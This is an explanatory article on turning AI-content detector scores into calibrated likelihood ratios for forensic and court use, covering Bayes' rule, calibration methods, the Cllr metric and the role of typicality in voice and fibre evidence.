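# Turning AI-content detector scores into likelihood ratios: does correcting for typicality prevent overstated evidence?

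## What does a likelihood ratio tell a court that a detector score does not?

AI-content detectors are programs that estimate whether a machine generated a text, image or sound recording. Most return a single number, called a score, and many display it as a percentage, such as "97% AI". Teachers and editors use these scores to decide what to check more closely. Courts encounter them when the origin of an item is disputed, for instance when a defendant says that the voice in an incriminating message was cloned.

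A court needs to know how strongly a detector score supports one account of the item over the other. Forensic scientists express this strength as a likelihood ratio (LR), which is the probability of the evidence if one account is true divided by its probability if the other is true. *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems* (Vergeer, 2023) describes the LR as widely accepted in most of Europe, Australia and New Zealand, and as accepted to some degree, with criticism, in the United States. A detector score is not an LR, and converting it into one requires assumptions. Bad assumptions can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

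Forensic work on voices and fibres has shown that it is a mistake to measure how closely an item resembles a suspected source without asking how many other items resemble that source just as closely. Forensic scientists correct for this by also considering how typical the item is. It is much less clear whether the same correction would stop experts from overstating evidence from AI detectors, because little published work combines the two fields.

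### Propositions, odds and Bayes' rule

Forensic scientists call the two competing accounts propositions. For a detector, they are usually "synthetic" (a machine generated the item) and "authentic" (a person wrote it, or a camera or microphone recorded it). Suppose 8% of synthetic items and 2% of authentic ones get a certain score. The LR for that score is 8/2 = 4. An LR of 1 means the score is equally probable under both propositions, so it doesn't help the court choose between them. An LR of 1/4 favours "authentic" as strongly as an LR of 4 favours "synthetic".

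The LR measures a change in belief, so it needs a belief to start from. That starting point is the prior odds: the probability of one proposition divided by the probability of the other, before anyone has heard the new evidence. A 1-in-100 chance that an item is synthetic gives prior odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule, in what statisticians call its odds form, then gives the posterior odds, the belief that a consistent reasoner should hold afterwards:

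posterior odds = prior odds × LR

Morrison and Enzinger (2019), in *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison*, illustrate the rule with a recording of an offender on an island of 101 people. Before any evidence, the defendant is no more likely to be the speaker than any other islander, so the prior odds are 1 to 100. A voice comparison with an LR of 5 raises them to 5 to 100, or 1 to 20. If the court already knew that the speaker was male, and half of the other islanders were male, the prior odds would be 1 to 50 and the same voice comparison would raise them to 1 to 10. The expert's work and the LR are the same in both versions, and the results differ only because the court's prior odds differ.

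The expert therefore reports the LR, and the judge or jury supplies the prior. Morrison and Enzinger give several reasons why the expert should not also report a posterior probability. The expert does not know the court's prior, and courts almost never state one. An expert who builds a prior from the rest of the case file risks bias, and the court may then count the same facts twice. Two experts who analyse the material in exactly the same way will report different percentages if they pick different arbitrary priors. Jurors do not have to do any arithmetic. Morrison and Enzinger offer the rule to explain what an LR means, and say expressly that they are not instructing courts how to reason.

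### What "97% AI" means

A detector's percentage means different things in different products. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* defines it as the amount of qualifying text that probably came from a language model, and Pangram describes its figure as the share of a document that is AI-generated or AI-assisted. A figure of 97% from either company estimates a quantity of text and cannot be read as odds. GPTZero (2026) defines its percentage as the model's confidence in its classification of the entire text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, notes that other detectors may display a rescaled model score, a percentile within some reference collection or a measure of similarity.

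Take the most favourable case, in which the 97% really is a posterior probability that the item is synthetic. It should then behave in a way that anyone can check. Writing for GPTZero, Adam, in *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores*, describes the ideal: among documents with predictions near 79%, the detector is right 79% of the time. (Adam adds that perfect agreement of this kind is "nearly impossible".)

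But every posterior contains a prior. Ferrer (2022) explains in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* that the probabilities a classifier outputs depend on the class proportions in its training data, or on the weights its designers gave to the classes. So the prior inside "97% AI" is the mix of synthetic and authentic items that the developers happened to collect or chose to simulate, which has no connection with the case before the court. Morrison and Enzinger warn about this kind of arbitrary prior, though here it comes from a training set.

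Anyone who knows the mix can take it out again. Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, gives the formula, which is Bayes' rule run backwards. With P for the displayed probability,

LR = (authentic share of training data ÷ synthetic share) × P ÷ (1 − P)

For P = 0.97, the last part is 0.97/0.03, or odds of about 32 to 1. If the training data were half synthetic and half authentic, the first part equals 1 and the LR is about 32. If the training data were 90% synthetic, the first part is 1/9 and the LR falls to about 3.6. In the second case, most of the confidence in "97%" comes from the high share of synthetic items in the training data. The last column below shows the result of applying each LR to a court's prior probability of 1 in 100 that the item is synthetic.

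| Synthetic share of training data | Displayed result | LR | Posterior probability from a prior of 1 in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97% AI | about 290 | about 75% |
| 50% | 97% AI | about 32 | about 25% |
| 90% | 97% AI | about 3.6 | about 3.5% |

In the middle row, prior odds of 1 to 99 multiplied by 32 give posterior odds of about 1 to 3, or a probability of about 25%. A detector can therefore display "97% AI" when it is reasonable to believe the probability is 25%. The display would be right for a collection in which half the items are synthetic, but this court has reason to think that synthetic items are rare.

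The conversion is exact algebra, but it gives a correct LR only if the detector's percentage is an accurate probability. Small errors near the top of the scale change the LR a great deal. Under balanced training, if the detector displays 97% when the correct figure is 95%, the LR rises from 19 to 32. Alsulaimawi derives a bound on the LR's relative error that grows as the probability nears 0 or 1. GPTZero can display "100% AI", which converts to an infinite LR.

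The formula also assumes that the two sets of training items resemble the material in the case. The LR depends on what is in those sets, though not on their relative sizes, and Ferrer notes that the likelihoods may or may not stay valid from one data set to the next. GPTZero's output is also harder to interpret because it has three classes (AI, Mixed and Human). The 3% left over from "97% AI" therefore covers texts of mixed origin as well as wholly human ones. The odds of 32 to 1 compare "wholly AI" with everything else, which may not be the alternative that the other side in the case is proposing.

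### Numbers that people mistake for the LR

Mistaking the LR for posterior odds, or the probability of the evidence for the probability of a proposition, is a common error known as the prosecutor's fallacy or the transposed conditional. The Open University describes the English case of R v Deen, in which a DNA expert gave the probability of a positive test as 1 in 3 million, then concluded that this was also the chance that the DNA came from someone other than Deen. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's official guidance for England and Wales, says experts should make clear that their opinion does not indicate which proposition is more likely to be true. That judgement depends on all the evidence and is for the judge or jury to make.

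With detectors, the error usually starts from the false-positive rate, the share of authentic items that a detector wrongly flags. "It flags only 5% of human essays, so this essay is 95% certain to be AI" makes the same error as the argument in R v Deen, with smaller numbers. Schnell considers a detector that flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, it flags about 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so a flagged essay has about a 16% chance of being AI-generated. If half are AI-generated, the chance is 95%. The LR of a flag is 0.95/0.05 = 19 in both cases.

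The false-positive rate is only the denominator of the likelihood ratio (LR). A court also needs the numerator, the share of synthetic items the detector flags, and a vendor who quotes only the false-positive rate leaves it out. If a detector flags 1% of authentic items, a flag has an LR of 90 when the detector catches 90% of synthetic items, but an LR of 5 when it catches 5% of them, as might happen when someone has paraphrased the output heavily.

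Accuracy, the share of items a detector classifies correctly, is even less informative. Suppose two detectors are both 95% accurate on a test with equal numbers of synthetic and authentic items. The first catches 99% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 9% of authentic ones, so its flag has an LR of 11. The second catches 91% and wrongly flags 1%, so its flag has an LR of 91. Accuracy also depends on the mix of items in the test, as a posterior probability does. GPTZero's published error rates, which run from under 2% for "highly confident" results to 14% or higher for "uncertain" ones, depend on that mix too.

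A flag also doesn't distinguish an item that barely crossed the threshold from one far above it. An LR for the score itself does, because it compares how often that score occurs among synthetic items with how often it occurs among authentic ones. Forensic scientists call this a score-based LR. A feature-based LR is calculated directly from the measured properties of the items, without using the score.

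### Similarity, typicality and overstated evidence

Suppose a fibre on a victim's coat matches the suspect's jumper in material and colour. Forensic scientists use "similarity" for how close the match is and "typicality" for how common such fibres are. If the jumper would almost certainly leave a fibre like this one, and one in five other garments would too, the likelihood ratio (LR) is about 5. If only one other garment in 5,000 would, the LR is about 5,000, even though the match is no closer. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026), a study of disputed authorship, describes the LR as the ratio of similarity to typicality.

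How common a feature is depends on the population considered. The relevant population is the set of alternative sources that the rival proposition refers to in the case. For example, an orange fibre that is rare in the country at large is common among the people who could have touched the coat if they all wore the same orange work uniform.

In a detector case, the possible sources are two whole classes, machine and human, rather than a particular object such as a jumper, so similarity and typicality need to be redefined. Similarity becomes how well the item fits what a generator would produce. Typicality becomes how common its properties are among authentic items of the relevant kind. A bland cover letter may closely match both what a language model would write and what most applicants write. Choosing the authentic items takes judgement because, as Schnell points out, there is no single distribution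 of human writing to compare with.

A system is well calibrated if its stated LRs match how often such values occur under each proposition. An LR of 32, for example, should turn up 32 times as often among synthetic items as among authentic ones. Forensic scientists also use "calibration" for the step that produces this match. Forensic text comparison needs that step just as AI detection does, because its leading methods typically output similarity scores, which need calibrating before anyone can read them as LRs, according to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026). A standard penalty, the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr), measures how misleading a system's LRs are on average.

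Evidence is overstated when the reported LR is further from 1, in the direction it points, than the data justify. For example, an expert overstates the case for "synthetic" by reporting 1,000 when the data support 30, and the case for "authentic" by reporting 1/1,000 when the data support 1/30. This definition assumes that a correct LR exists. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* treats the expert's LR as an estimate of a true but unknown value, subject to sampling uncertainty, and rejects LRs based on subjective personal probabilities.

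An LR can mislead in a single case without being overstated. Even with a perfectly calibrated system, up to 1 in 32 authentic items can receive an LR of 32 or more in favour of AI generation. LRs are overstated when authentic items receive such high values more often than the stated LRs allow. This can happen when the calculation leaves out typicality or ignores the mix of AI-generated and authentic items in the training data. It can also happen when the sample of authentic items comes from the wrong population or when there is too little data to support a large LR. The question is which of these errors a correction for typicality would remove.

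## How is a score converted into a calibrated likelihood ratio?

An outside expert can rarely confirm that a detector's percentage is an accurate probability, but can treat it as just a number and measure how often that number occurs among items of known origin.

### The procedure

The expert collects synthetic and authentic items that resemble the questioned item and runs them through the detector. The expert then fits a curve to each group's scores, showing how common each score is in that group. The LR is the height of the synthetic curve at the questioned item's score, divided by the height of the authentic curve at the same score. Finally, the expert tests the conversion on new items, because a conversion usually performs better on the items used to fit it.

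*In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics* (Morrison, 2021) describes a general arrangement in which a complex model turns an item's many measured features into a score and a much simpler model turns the score into a likelihood ratio. The two models and the final test each need separate data. The simple model needs only a moderate amount because its input is a single number and it may have only two quantities to estimate. With a commercial detector, the developer has already built the complex model and the expert supplies the simple one.

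Morrison warns that the conversion will miscalibrate the output if the collected items do not represent the relevant population and the conditions of the case. For example, a conversion that fits one image generator may be wrong for another.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector's authentic scores average -2 and its synthetic scores average 4. Each set follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 3. The questioned item scores 5. At that score, the synthetic curve has a height of about 0.126 and the authentic curve a height of about 0.0087. Dividing the first height by the second gives an LR of about 14.

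When two Gaussians have the same standard deviation, the squared terms in their formulas cancel and the natural logarithm of the LR becomes a straight-line function of the score s:

ln LR = b × (s − m)

Here m is the midpoint between the two averages, and b is the distance between them divided by the square of the standard deviation. In the example, m = 1 and b = 6/9 = 0.667, so

ln LR = 0.667 × (s − 1)

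A score of 5 gives ln LR = 2.67, and e^2.67 is about 14. A score of 1 gives an LR of exactly 1.

A detector's scores need this conversion even when they already look like log-LRs, with positive numbers for "synthetic" and negative ones for "authentic". Reading a raw score of 5 as a log-LR gives an LR of e^5, or 148, which is ten times too strong. The error grows with the score. At 10, the raw reading gives about 22,000, while the correct LR is about 400. A score of -5 supports "authentic" by a factor of 55, but the raw reading gives 148. Speaker recognition has the same problem. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) says that scores from the systems in use cannot be read directly as log-LRs, even when the software computes them as log-LRs.

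### "The LR of the LR is the LR"

A likelihood ratio (LR) is well calibrated if a value of, say, 10 occurs 10 times as often among synthetic items as among authentic ones. Forensic statisticians summarize this as "the LR of the LR is the LR." The raw reading of 148 in the example fails this check because that value occurs only 14 times as often among synthetic items as among authentic ones.

Van Leeuwen and Brümmer prove that, under the model that produced an LR, computing an LR from that LR returns the same number. This is because the score affects the model's posterior odds only through the LR, so replacing the score with the LR loses no information about those odds. But the proof relies on the model's own probabilities. The frequencies observed on independent items may differ from those probabilities, in which case the LR is badly calibrated.

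This property implies that the LRs a calibrated system gives to authentic items must average exactly 1. Most are well below 1, but a few large, misleading values raise the average. In the example, the raw readings for authentic items average about 12 instead of 1. The average is hard to use as a practical test because it depends heavily on rare extreme values. Morrison reports that measures based on it performed poorly in simulations.

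Van Leeuwen and Brümmer also show that if calibrated log-LRs for authentic items follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, those for synthetic items must be Gaussian with the same σ. The averages must be -σ²/2 for authentic items and +σ²/2 for synthetic ones. The converted scores in the example meet these conditions, with averages of -2 and +2 and a standard deviation of 2.

None of this makes a system informative. A system that gives every item an LR of 1 is perfectly calibrated and useless.

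### Four converters

Real scores seldom form two neat bell curves of equal width, so experts need methods that cope with other shapes.

**Kernel density estimation** makes no assumption about the overall shape of the curves. It places a small bump at each collected score and adds the bumps to form each curve. This flexibility means the LR can fall as the score rises. If a few authentic items happen to cluster around 6, an item scoring 6 may get a lower LR than one scoring 5. Morrison (2024) argues in *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios* that a conversion should never reverse the order of the scores in this way. The method is also unreliable at extreme scores, where both curves are close to zero and their ratio can depend on one or two items.

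In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied both kernel densities and the straight-line formula to detectors of synthetic speech. They trained five small models, each to recognise one flaw that speech synthesis can leave behind, such as an unnaturally smooth spectrum. They converted each model's output into a log-LR and added the five log-LRs. Adding them is correct only if the outputs are independent under each proposition. If two models respond to the same flaw, the sum counts it twice, so two LRs of 14 combine to give 196 when the correct LR may be only 14. This can happen even if each model is well calibrated on its own.

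**Logistic regression** is the usual choice in forensic work. Like the formula in the example, it multiplies the score by a slope and adds an intercept, but it chooses these two numbers so that the resulting probabilities best predict the known origins. The expert has to weight the two classes as if they were equally common, as *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* explains. Without that weighting, the intercept depends on the proportions of the two classes in the collection, and the result contains a hidden prior, as "97% AI" does.

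Logistic regression tolerates departures from the bell shape better than the formula does, but it can still only fit a straight line. This goes wrong in Morrison's example of glass-fragment comparisons, where the same-source scores clustered around 9 and the different-source scores ran down to about -300. At the bottom of that range, the straight line gave an LR of about 1 in 10^76, while a curved conversion of the same data gave about 1 in 468,000. Logistic regression also doesn't calculate the two curves, so an expert can't show a court the two heights whose ratio is the LR.

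**The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV)** assumes only that a higher score never gives a lower LR. It sorts the items from lowest to highest score and labels each one 1 if synthetic and 0 if authentic. Wherever a value is larger than the next one, it pools the two and replaces both with their average, repeating this until the values never fall. Six items with the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. With three items in each class, the corresponding LRs are 0, 0, 1, 1, infinity and infinity.

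The infinite values are a serious defect. They arise because no authentic item in this tiny collection scored as high as the top two, which doesn't prove that none could. Adding a small correction to the counts makes the values finite, but the conversion is still a step function, with steps whose positions depend on individual items.

**Bi-Gaussianized calibration**, which Morrison proposed, transforms the scores so that their distributions approach the ideal pair of bell curves described by van Leeuwen and Brümmer. The expert first measures how well the detector separates the two classes, for example by its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where it misses synthetic items as often as it wrongly flags authentic ones. Each equal error rate determines one ideal pair, and the 16% in the worked example gives σ = 2. The expert then merges all the scores, giving each class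 equal total weight, and finds the questioned item's rank among them. The item receives the log-LR that has the same rank in the ideal pair. In the example, a score of 5 again gives a likelihood ratio of about 14.

This conversion can curve without reversing the order of the scores. In Morrison's tests on simulated scores, voices and glass, its results were closer to the ideal curves than logistic regression's were, and the two methods had similar Cllr values. The comparison somewhat favours this conversion because it is designed to match those curves. Morrison acknowledges that the ideal curves do not show the true LRs, which are unknowable for real data, and that a different family of calibrated curves would have given a different target.

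When scores are roughly Gaussian, the choice of converter may make little difference. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer fitted the straight-line formula and logistic regression to about 427,000 speaker comparisons and tested both on 10 million others, covering 25 combinations of recording length. The average Cllr was 0.375 for the formula and 0.376 for logistic regression. They still advise against the formula as a general technique, because it is likely to fail on scores that do not look Gaussian.

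### What Cllr penalises

Cllr measures the quality of a set of LRs for items of known origin:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over synthetic items + average of log₂(1 + LR) over authentic items]

Each item adds a cost that depends on how far its LR points in the wrong direction. For an authentic item, the costs are:

| LR given to an authentic item | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| 1/1,000 | 0.0014 |
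| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 |

Suppose a test includes 100 authentic items. The system correctly gives 99 of them an LR of 1/1,000 and wrongly gives the last one an LR of 1,000. That error adds about 70 times as much to Cllr as the other 99 items together. It raises the average penalty for authentic items by 0.1 and Cllr by 0.05. An authentic item with an infinite LR would make Cllr infinite, whatever the other LRs were.

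In the worked example, reading the raw scores as log-LRs gives a Cllr of about 0.6, and converting them first lowers it to about 0.5.

Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, reviewed 136 publications on automated LR systems but could not say what a good Cllr would be, because the values depended so much on the test data. Of those publications, 80 reported a Cllr. In speaker recognition alone the values ran from 0.0002 to 0.98, and one face-comparison system scored 1.66, which is worse than giving every item an LR of 1.

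### Separating discrimination from calibration

A system can have a high Cllr because of poor discrimination, meaning it often ranks authentic items above synthetic ones, or because of poor calibration, meaning it attaches the wrong LRs even if it ranks the items well. The raw and converted scores in the example rank every item identically, so the whole difference between 0.6 and 0.5 is due to calibration.

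To separate discrimination from calibration, researchers run PAV on the test results, using the known origins of the test items. Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*, prove that no other order-preserving conversion can do better on those items, whether judged by Cllr or by any other scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. The Cllr that remains after PAV (Cllr-min) therefore measures discrimination, and the amount that PAV removed (Cllr-cal) measures calibration. As van Lierop and colleagues point out, a large Cllr-cal can mean that the LRs were either too strong or too weak, so it cannot by itself show that a system overstates evidence.

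The proof applies only to the items used to fit PAV. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) states that PAV loses its guarantee when researchers evaluate it on different data. Because PAV is fitted using the true labels, it also fits chance patterns in the sample. Even random scores, which carry no information, will almost always have a Cllr below 1 when evaluated on the data used for fitting.

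In one of Morrison's simulations, the correct LRs were known because the data were artificial. On the scores used for fitting, the Cllr was 0.251 for the correct LRs and 0.231 for PAV, so PAV's LRs appeared better than the correct ones. On new scores, PAV's LRs were worse, with a Cllr of 0.220 compared with 0.212 for the correct LRs.

An expert who reports the Cllr obtained after fitting PAV to the test data is therefore describing a better system than the one used in the case. The same fit also makes Cllr-cal too high, so calibration looks worse than it is. When Morrison simulated perfectly calibrated systems, the typical Cllr-cal was above zero and varied 27-fold between systems. He concludes that experts should not use PAV-based measures in casework to judge a system that has already been calibrated, though he does not rule them out for research.

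### The fibre dispute

In 2019 and 2020, forensic scientists disagreed over whether an expert should recalibrate LRs at all, in a dispute about ink and textile fibres. LRs for fibres go back to *Evaluation of the Likelihood Ratio for Fibre Transfer Evidence in Criminal Cases* (Evett, Cage and Aitken, 1987). The paper compared the colour of a single fibre from a crime scene with that of fibres of known origin, and used kernel densities over a collection of 8,000 fibres to estimate how rare the colour was.

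Aitken, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The evaluation of evidence for microspectrophotometry data using functional data analysis*, worked with much richer measurements. A microspectrophotometer records a curve of how much light a tiny sample absorbs or lets through at each wavelength. The curves came from 40 blue inks, 20 red woollen textiles and 20 red cotton ones. They summarised each curve with up to nine numbers and modelled how those numbers vary within and between sources. The LR compared the proposition that two samples had the same source with the proposition that they did not.

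The system separated the samples fairly well. With three woollen fibre curves on each side and eight numbers per curve, it wrongly favoured "same source" in 1% of different-source comparisons and "different sources" in 14% of same-source comparisons. Half of those same-source comparisons compared a group of curves with itself, which can hardly produce an error, so the error rate for the other half was probably nearer 28%. The test data also came from the same collection the team used to build the model.

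For different-source pairs in that wool test, the average log₁₀ LR was -56, which corresponds to an LR of 10^-56. In one ink test the average was -341. Aitken and colleagues called such values unrealistic for reporting and proposed a cap of one billion. But they rejected calibration, arguing that a case concerns one particular LR and that it makes no sense to talk of the probability of an LR.

Vergeer, Alberink and colleagues (2020) replied in *Why calibrating LR-systems is best practice* that the values were not LRs. They showed that the values were badly calibrated, treated them as scores, and converted them into well-calibrated LRs.

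In a *Letter to the Editor in response to FSI 314 (2020) 110388* (2020), Aitken and colleagues accepted that their model was poorly calibrated but rejected adjusting its output to correct this. They argued that the model's output was a likelihood ratio by definition and that an adjusted number is not one. They compared the situation to a weather forecaster whose 90% predictions come true only 70% of the time. In their view, the forecaster should build a better model rather than automatically change 90% to 70%.

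The argument from definition is weaker than it looks, because the recalibrated number is also an LR, but for different evidence. It is based on the probability of the system's output under each proposition, while the original is based on the probability of the curves. *Bayesian calibration for forensic evidence reporting* (2014) explicitly takes this approach in speaker recognition, treating the score as the evidence in the trial. The original number is the ratio of the probabilities only if the model is right, and Aitken and colleagues had conceded that the number was not well calibrated.

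They make a better point about the limits of recalibration. An order-preserving conversion leaves every ranking error in place and cannot recover information that the model failed to extract from the curves. A better model might correct those errors and recover that information. But a court has to decide the case with the existing model, so it should use the recalibrated value, just as someone deciding today whether to carry an umbrella should read that forecaster's "90%" as 70%.

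A better model may also need more data than forensic scientists have. Aitken and colleagues had 20 woollen textiles from which to estimate the 36 variances and covariances that describe how eight numbers vary together between textiles. Morrison cites their study as an example of how limited data can miscalibrate even a fairly simple model. A straight-line recalibration requires estimating only two quantities, but it needs items that the first model has not used, and few can be set aside from 20 textiles.

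More recent work suggests that better models reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) tested 21 training runs of a neural network system that works from measured features. Every run was clearly better calibrated than the raw output of an older statistical model, but the most extreme LRs were about ten times too strong even in the best run.

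The case for recalibration is stronger for AI detectors than for fibres. An expert who testifies about a commercial detector's score usually cannot rebuild the detector. Unlike Aitken's ratio, the score also did not come from a model of both propositions, so there is no original LR that recalibration would alter.

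## Why can a calibrated similarity score still misstate the evidence?

Recalibration cannot restore information missing from a score. When an expert compares a questioned item with a known source, such as a suspect's voice or jumper, the score often measures only how alike the two are. Even if the expert calibrates that score perfectly, the reported strength of evidence can be wrong for the pair in the case. Two ordinary voices can be as alike as two unusual ones. Both pairs then get the same score, and no conversion can give them different LRs.

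### A population with known answers

Morrison and Enzinger (2018), in *Score based procedures for the calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, simulated a population so that they could compare scores against correct LRs, which are unknowable for real voices or fibres. Each source has one measurable property. The sources' averages follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and repeated measurements of a single source scatter around its average with a standard deviation of 1. Measurements across the population therefore have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24.

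The LR compares the proposition that the questioned item came from the known source with the proposition that it came from a source drawn at random from the population. The correct LR is the height of the known source's curve at the questioned value, divided by the height of the population's curve at the same value. Morrison (2015), in *Calculation of Forensic Likelihood Ratios*, identifies the numerator with similarity and the denominator with typicality.

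Morrison and Enzinger chose two known sources, one with an average of 0, which is as typical as a source can be, and one with an average of 2. They compared each with 41 questioned values, spread up to 2 units on either side. They also drew 1,000 sets of training data, each with 300 sources and 90 measurements per source, and used them to test three kinds of score:

- The similarity-only score is the height of the known source's curve at the questioned value. It depends only on how far that value is from the source's average.
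- The similarity-and-typicality score is the same height divided by the height of the population's curve.
- The anchored score is again the similarity height, but with a conversion built for each case. Further measurements of the known source supply the same-source scores, and comparisons of the questioned item with every source in the population sample supply the different-source scores.

They converted all three with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, so that the choice of converter would not favour any of them.

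The similarity-only LRs were mostly far from the correct ones. They gave the same curve for both known sources, shifted sideways, although the correct curve for the less typical source is lopsided. The similarity-and-typicality LRs came closest to the correct values and reproduced the lopsided curve. The anchored LRs were further off, and the method needs an extra sample from the known source, which may not be available in a real case.

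Morrison and Enzinger also tried a cruder procedure that the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology recommended in 2016. The examiner first declares a "match" or a "non-match" according to a threshold, then reports how often each declaration occurs for same-source and different-source pairs. The procedure's LRs were much worse than those from any of the three scores, at every threshold they tried.

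The similarity-and-typicality score's success is less impressive than it looks, because in this simulation the score was already a well-calibrated LR, calculated with the right kind of model. Morrison and Enzinger acknowledge that converting it made it slightly worse. The experiment is good evidence against similarity-only scores, but weaker evidence that a realistic score that accounts for typicality will come close to the correct LR, because real models are never this accurate.

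### How large is the error?

The population is simple enough that we can calculate the error by hand, assuming the expert knows the source's average exactly and has unlimited training data. We can use the plain difference between the questioned value and the known source's average as the score, because it carries the same information as the similarity-only score.

If the item came from the known source, the difference has a standard deviation of 1. If it came from another source, both values vary, and the standard deviation is √(4 + 5) = 3. At a difference of zero, the same-source curve is three times as high as the different-source curve, so a perfect match gets an LR of 3 whatever the two matching values are.

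The correct LR depends on where it occurs. For a perfect match with a source whose average is m, dividing the two heights gives

correct LR = √5 × e^(m²/10)

| Average of the known source | Correct LR for a perfect match | LR from the difference score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 4 | 11 | 3 |

The difference score overstates the evidence from typical matches and understates it from rare ones. It switches from one to the other at about 1.7 units from the population mean, and 61% of sources are closer to the mean than that.

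The score can even favour the wrong hypothesis when the match is imperfect. Suppose we compare a known source that averages 2 with questioned values of 0 and 4. Both values differ from the average by 2, so both get an LR of about 0.5, which slightly favours a different source. The correct LR is 0.3 for the value of 0 but 1.5 for the value of 4. Values as high as 4 are so unusual in this population that a source averaging 2 explains them better than a randomly chosen source does, even though the fit is poor.

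The score overstates the evidence from a typical match more when sources differ more widely. If the standard deviation between sources is r times the standard deviation within a source, a perfect match at the population mean has a correct LR of √(1 + r²), while the difference score gives √(1 + 2r²). With r = 2 these are 2.2 and 3, an overstatement of 34%. As r grows, the overstatement approaches a factor of √2, or about 41%.

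An error of 41% would hardly matter to a court, but it multiplies when the expert measures several independent properties. If there are ten and the source is average in all of them, the overstatement approaches (√2)¹⁰ = 32. Even with r = 2, the difference score gives an LR of about 59,000 when the measurements support 3,125. These are the worst cases for a perfect match. Few sources are average in ten respects, and for a source that is unusual in several of them, the score understates the evidence.

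### How voice comparison builds typicality in

Forensic voice comparison avoids this problem by including the population in the score. Software cuts a recording into short frames and describes the sound in each with a few dozen numbers. The expert fits a statistical model to recordings of many speakers from the relevant population, then adjusts a copy to fit the suspect's recordings more closely. For each frame of the questioned recording, the software divides the probability density under the suspect's model by the density under the population model and takes the logarithm. The score is the average of these logarithms over all the frames.

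A frame that fits the suspect's model well adds nothing to this score if it fits the population model equally well. Only sounds that the suspect makes more often than other people do can raise it. Like other speaker-recognition scores, the result still needs converting, because neighbouring frames are not independent and the expert must estimate many quantities from limited data.

Morrison and Enzinger tested the effect on recordings that reproduced the conditions of a real case. The questioned recordings reproduced a telephone call with office noise and compression, and the known recordings reproduced a police interview in a room with echoes and a ventilation system. They built the population model from 105 speakers and made the comparisons with 223 recordings of another 61. They excluded the speakers in each comparison from the data used to convert its score to a likelihood ratio. For one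 set of scores they used the output of the suspect's model alone, and for the other they divided it by the output of the population model.

Similarity alone gave a Cllr of 1.018, slightly worse than assigning every comparison a likelihood ratio of 1. Dividing by the population model lowered it to 0.415. Both figures improved when Morrison and Enzinger replaced the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm with logistic regression, and the gap between them stayed about the same.

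In this test, typicality greatly improved the system, mainly by helping it tell speakers apart. It didn't reduce overstatement, because nearly all the similarity-only LRs were close to 1 and so gave little information either way. This is probably because some recordings fit any model of speech badly, due to what the person says or how noisy the line is. Their frames have low probability densities under both the right and the wrong speaker's model, and this variation between recordings obscures the differences between speakers. Dividing by the population model cancels most of that variation.

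Designers of speaker recognition systems have for years divided by a population model so that they can use one decision threshold for every speaker. They usually train that model on a large, varied collection of voices, but a forensic expert needs one trained on voices from the relevant population. Morrison and Enzinger cite a test from Enzinger's 2016 doctoral thesis, which compared a system whose population model was trained on the relevant population with one whose model was trained on a different population. Both systems were calibrated on pairs from the relevant population, but this did not make up for the wrong population model, and the system that used it performed much worse.

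### Common-source methods and percentile ranks

An expert who has measured the properties may not need a score. *Taking account of typicality in calculation of likelihood ratios* (Morrison, 2025) compares two ways to calculate the LR directly. A specific-source method models the known source from its own measurements, as in the simulation. A common-source method treats the known source as another draw from the population. It compares how probable both sets of measurements are if they came from one random source with how probable they are if they came from two different random sources.

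Both methods take account of typicality. Suppose the expert has only one measurement of each item in the simulated population, and the two measurements are identical. The common-source LR is 1.7 if both are 0, 2.4 if both are 2 and 6.9 if both are 4. A score based on their difference gives an LR of 2.2 in all three cases. These LRs are lower than those in the table because a single measurement gives less information about the known source than the source's exact average does.

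Morrison recommends the common-source method for most cases because experts seldom have enough suitable data to model one particular source. According to Vergeer, a common-source method for a single property needs about three measurements of each item in the case and about 20 sources from each background population, which the expert can reuse in later cases. A specific-source method needs many measurements of the known source, and new ones for every case. With many properties, even the common-source method becomes demanding, so experts turn to scores.

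One proposed shortcut is to keep the similarity score but replace each measurement with its percentile rank, the share of the population below it. This spreads out values in the middle of the scale, where they are common, and compresses those at the ends. In the simulated population, values of 0 and 0.5 are nearly 9 percentile points apart, while 4 and 4.5 are only 1.5 points apart. The same gap therefore counts as a closer match when the values are rare, so the score shifts in the right direction.

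Morrison's article concludes that percentile ranks do not properly account for typicality. Two identical values have identical ranks, so the difference is zero whether the values are common or rare, and every perfect match still gets the same LR. In the simulated population, that LR is 5. Ranks therefore overstate the evidence for the most typical source, where the correct LR is 2.2, by more than the plain difference did, and they still understate it for the source at 4, where the correct LR is 11.

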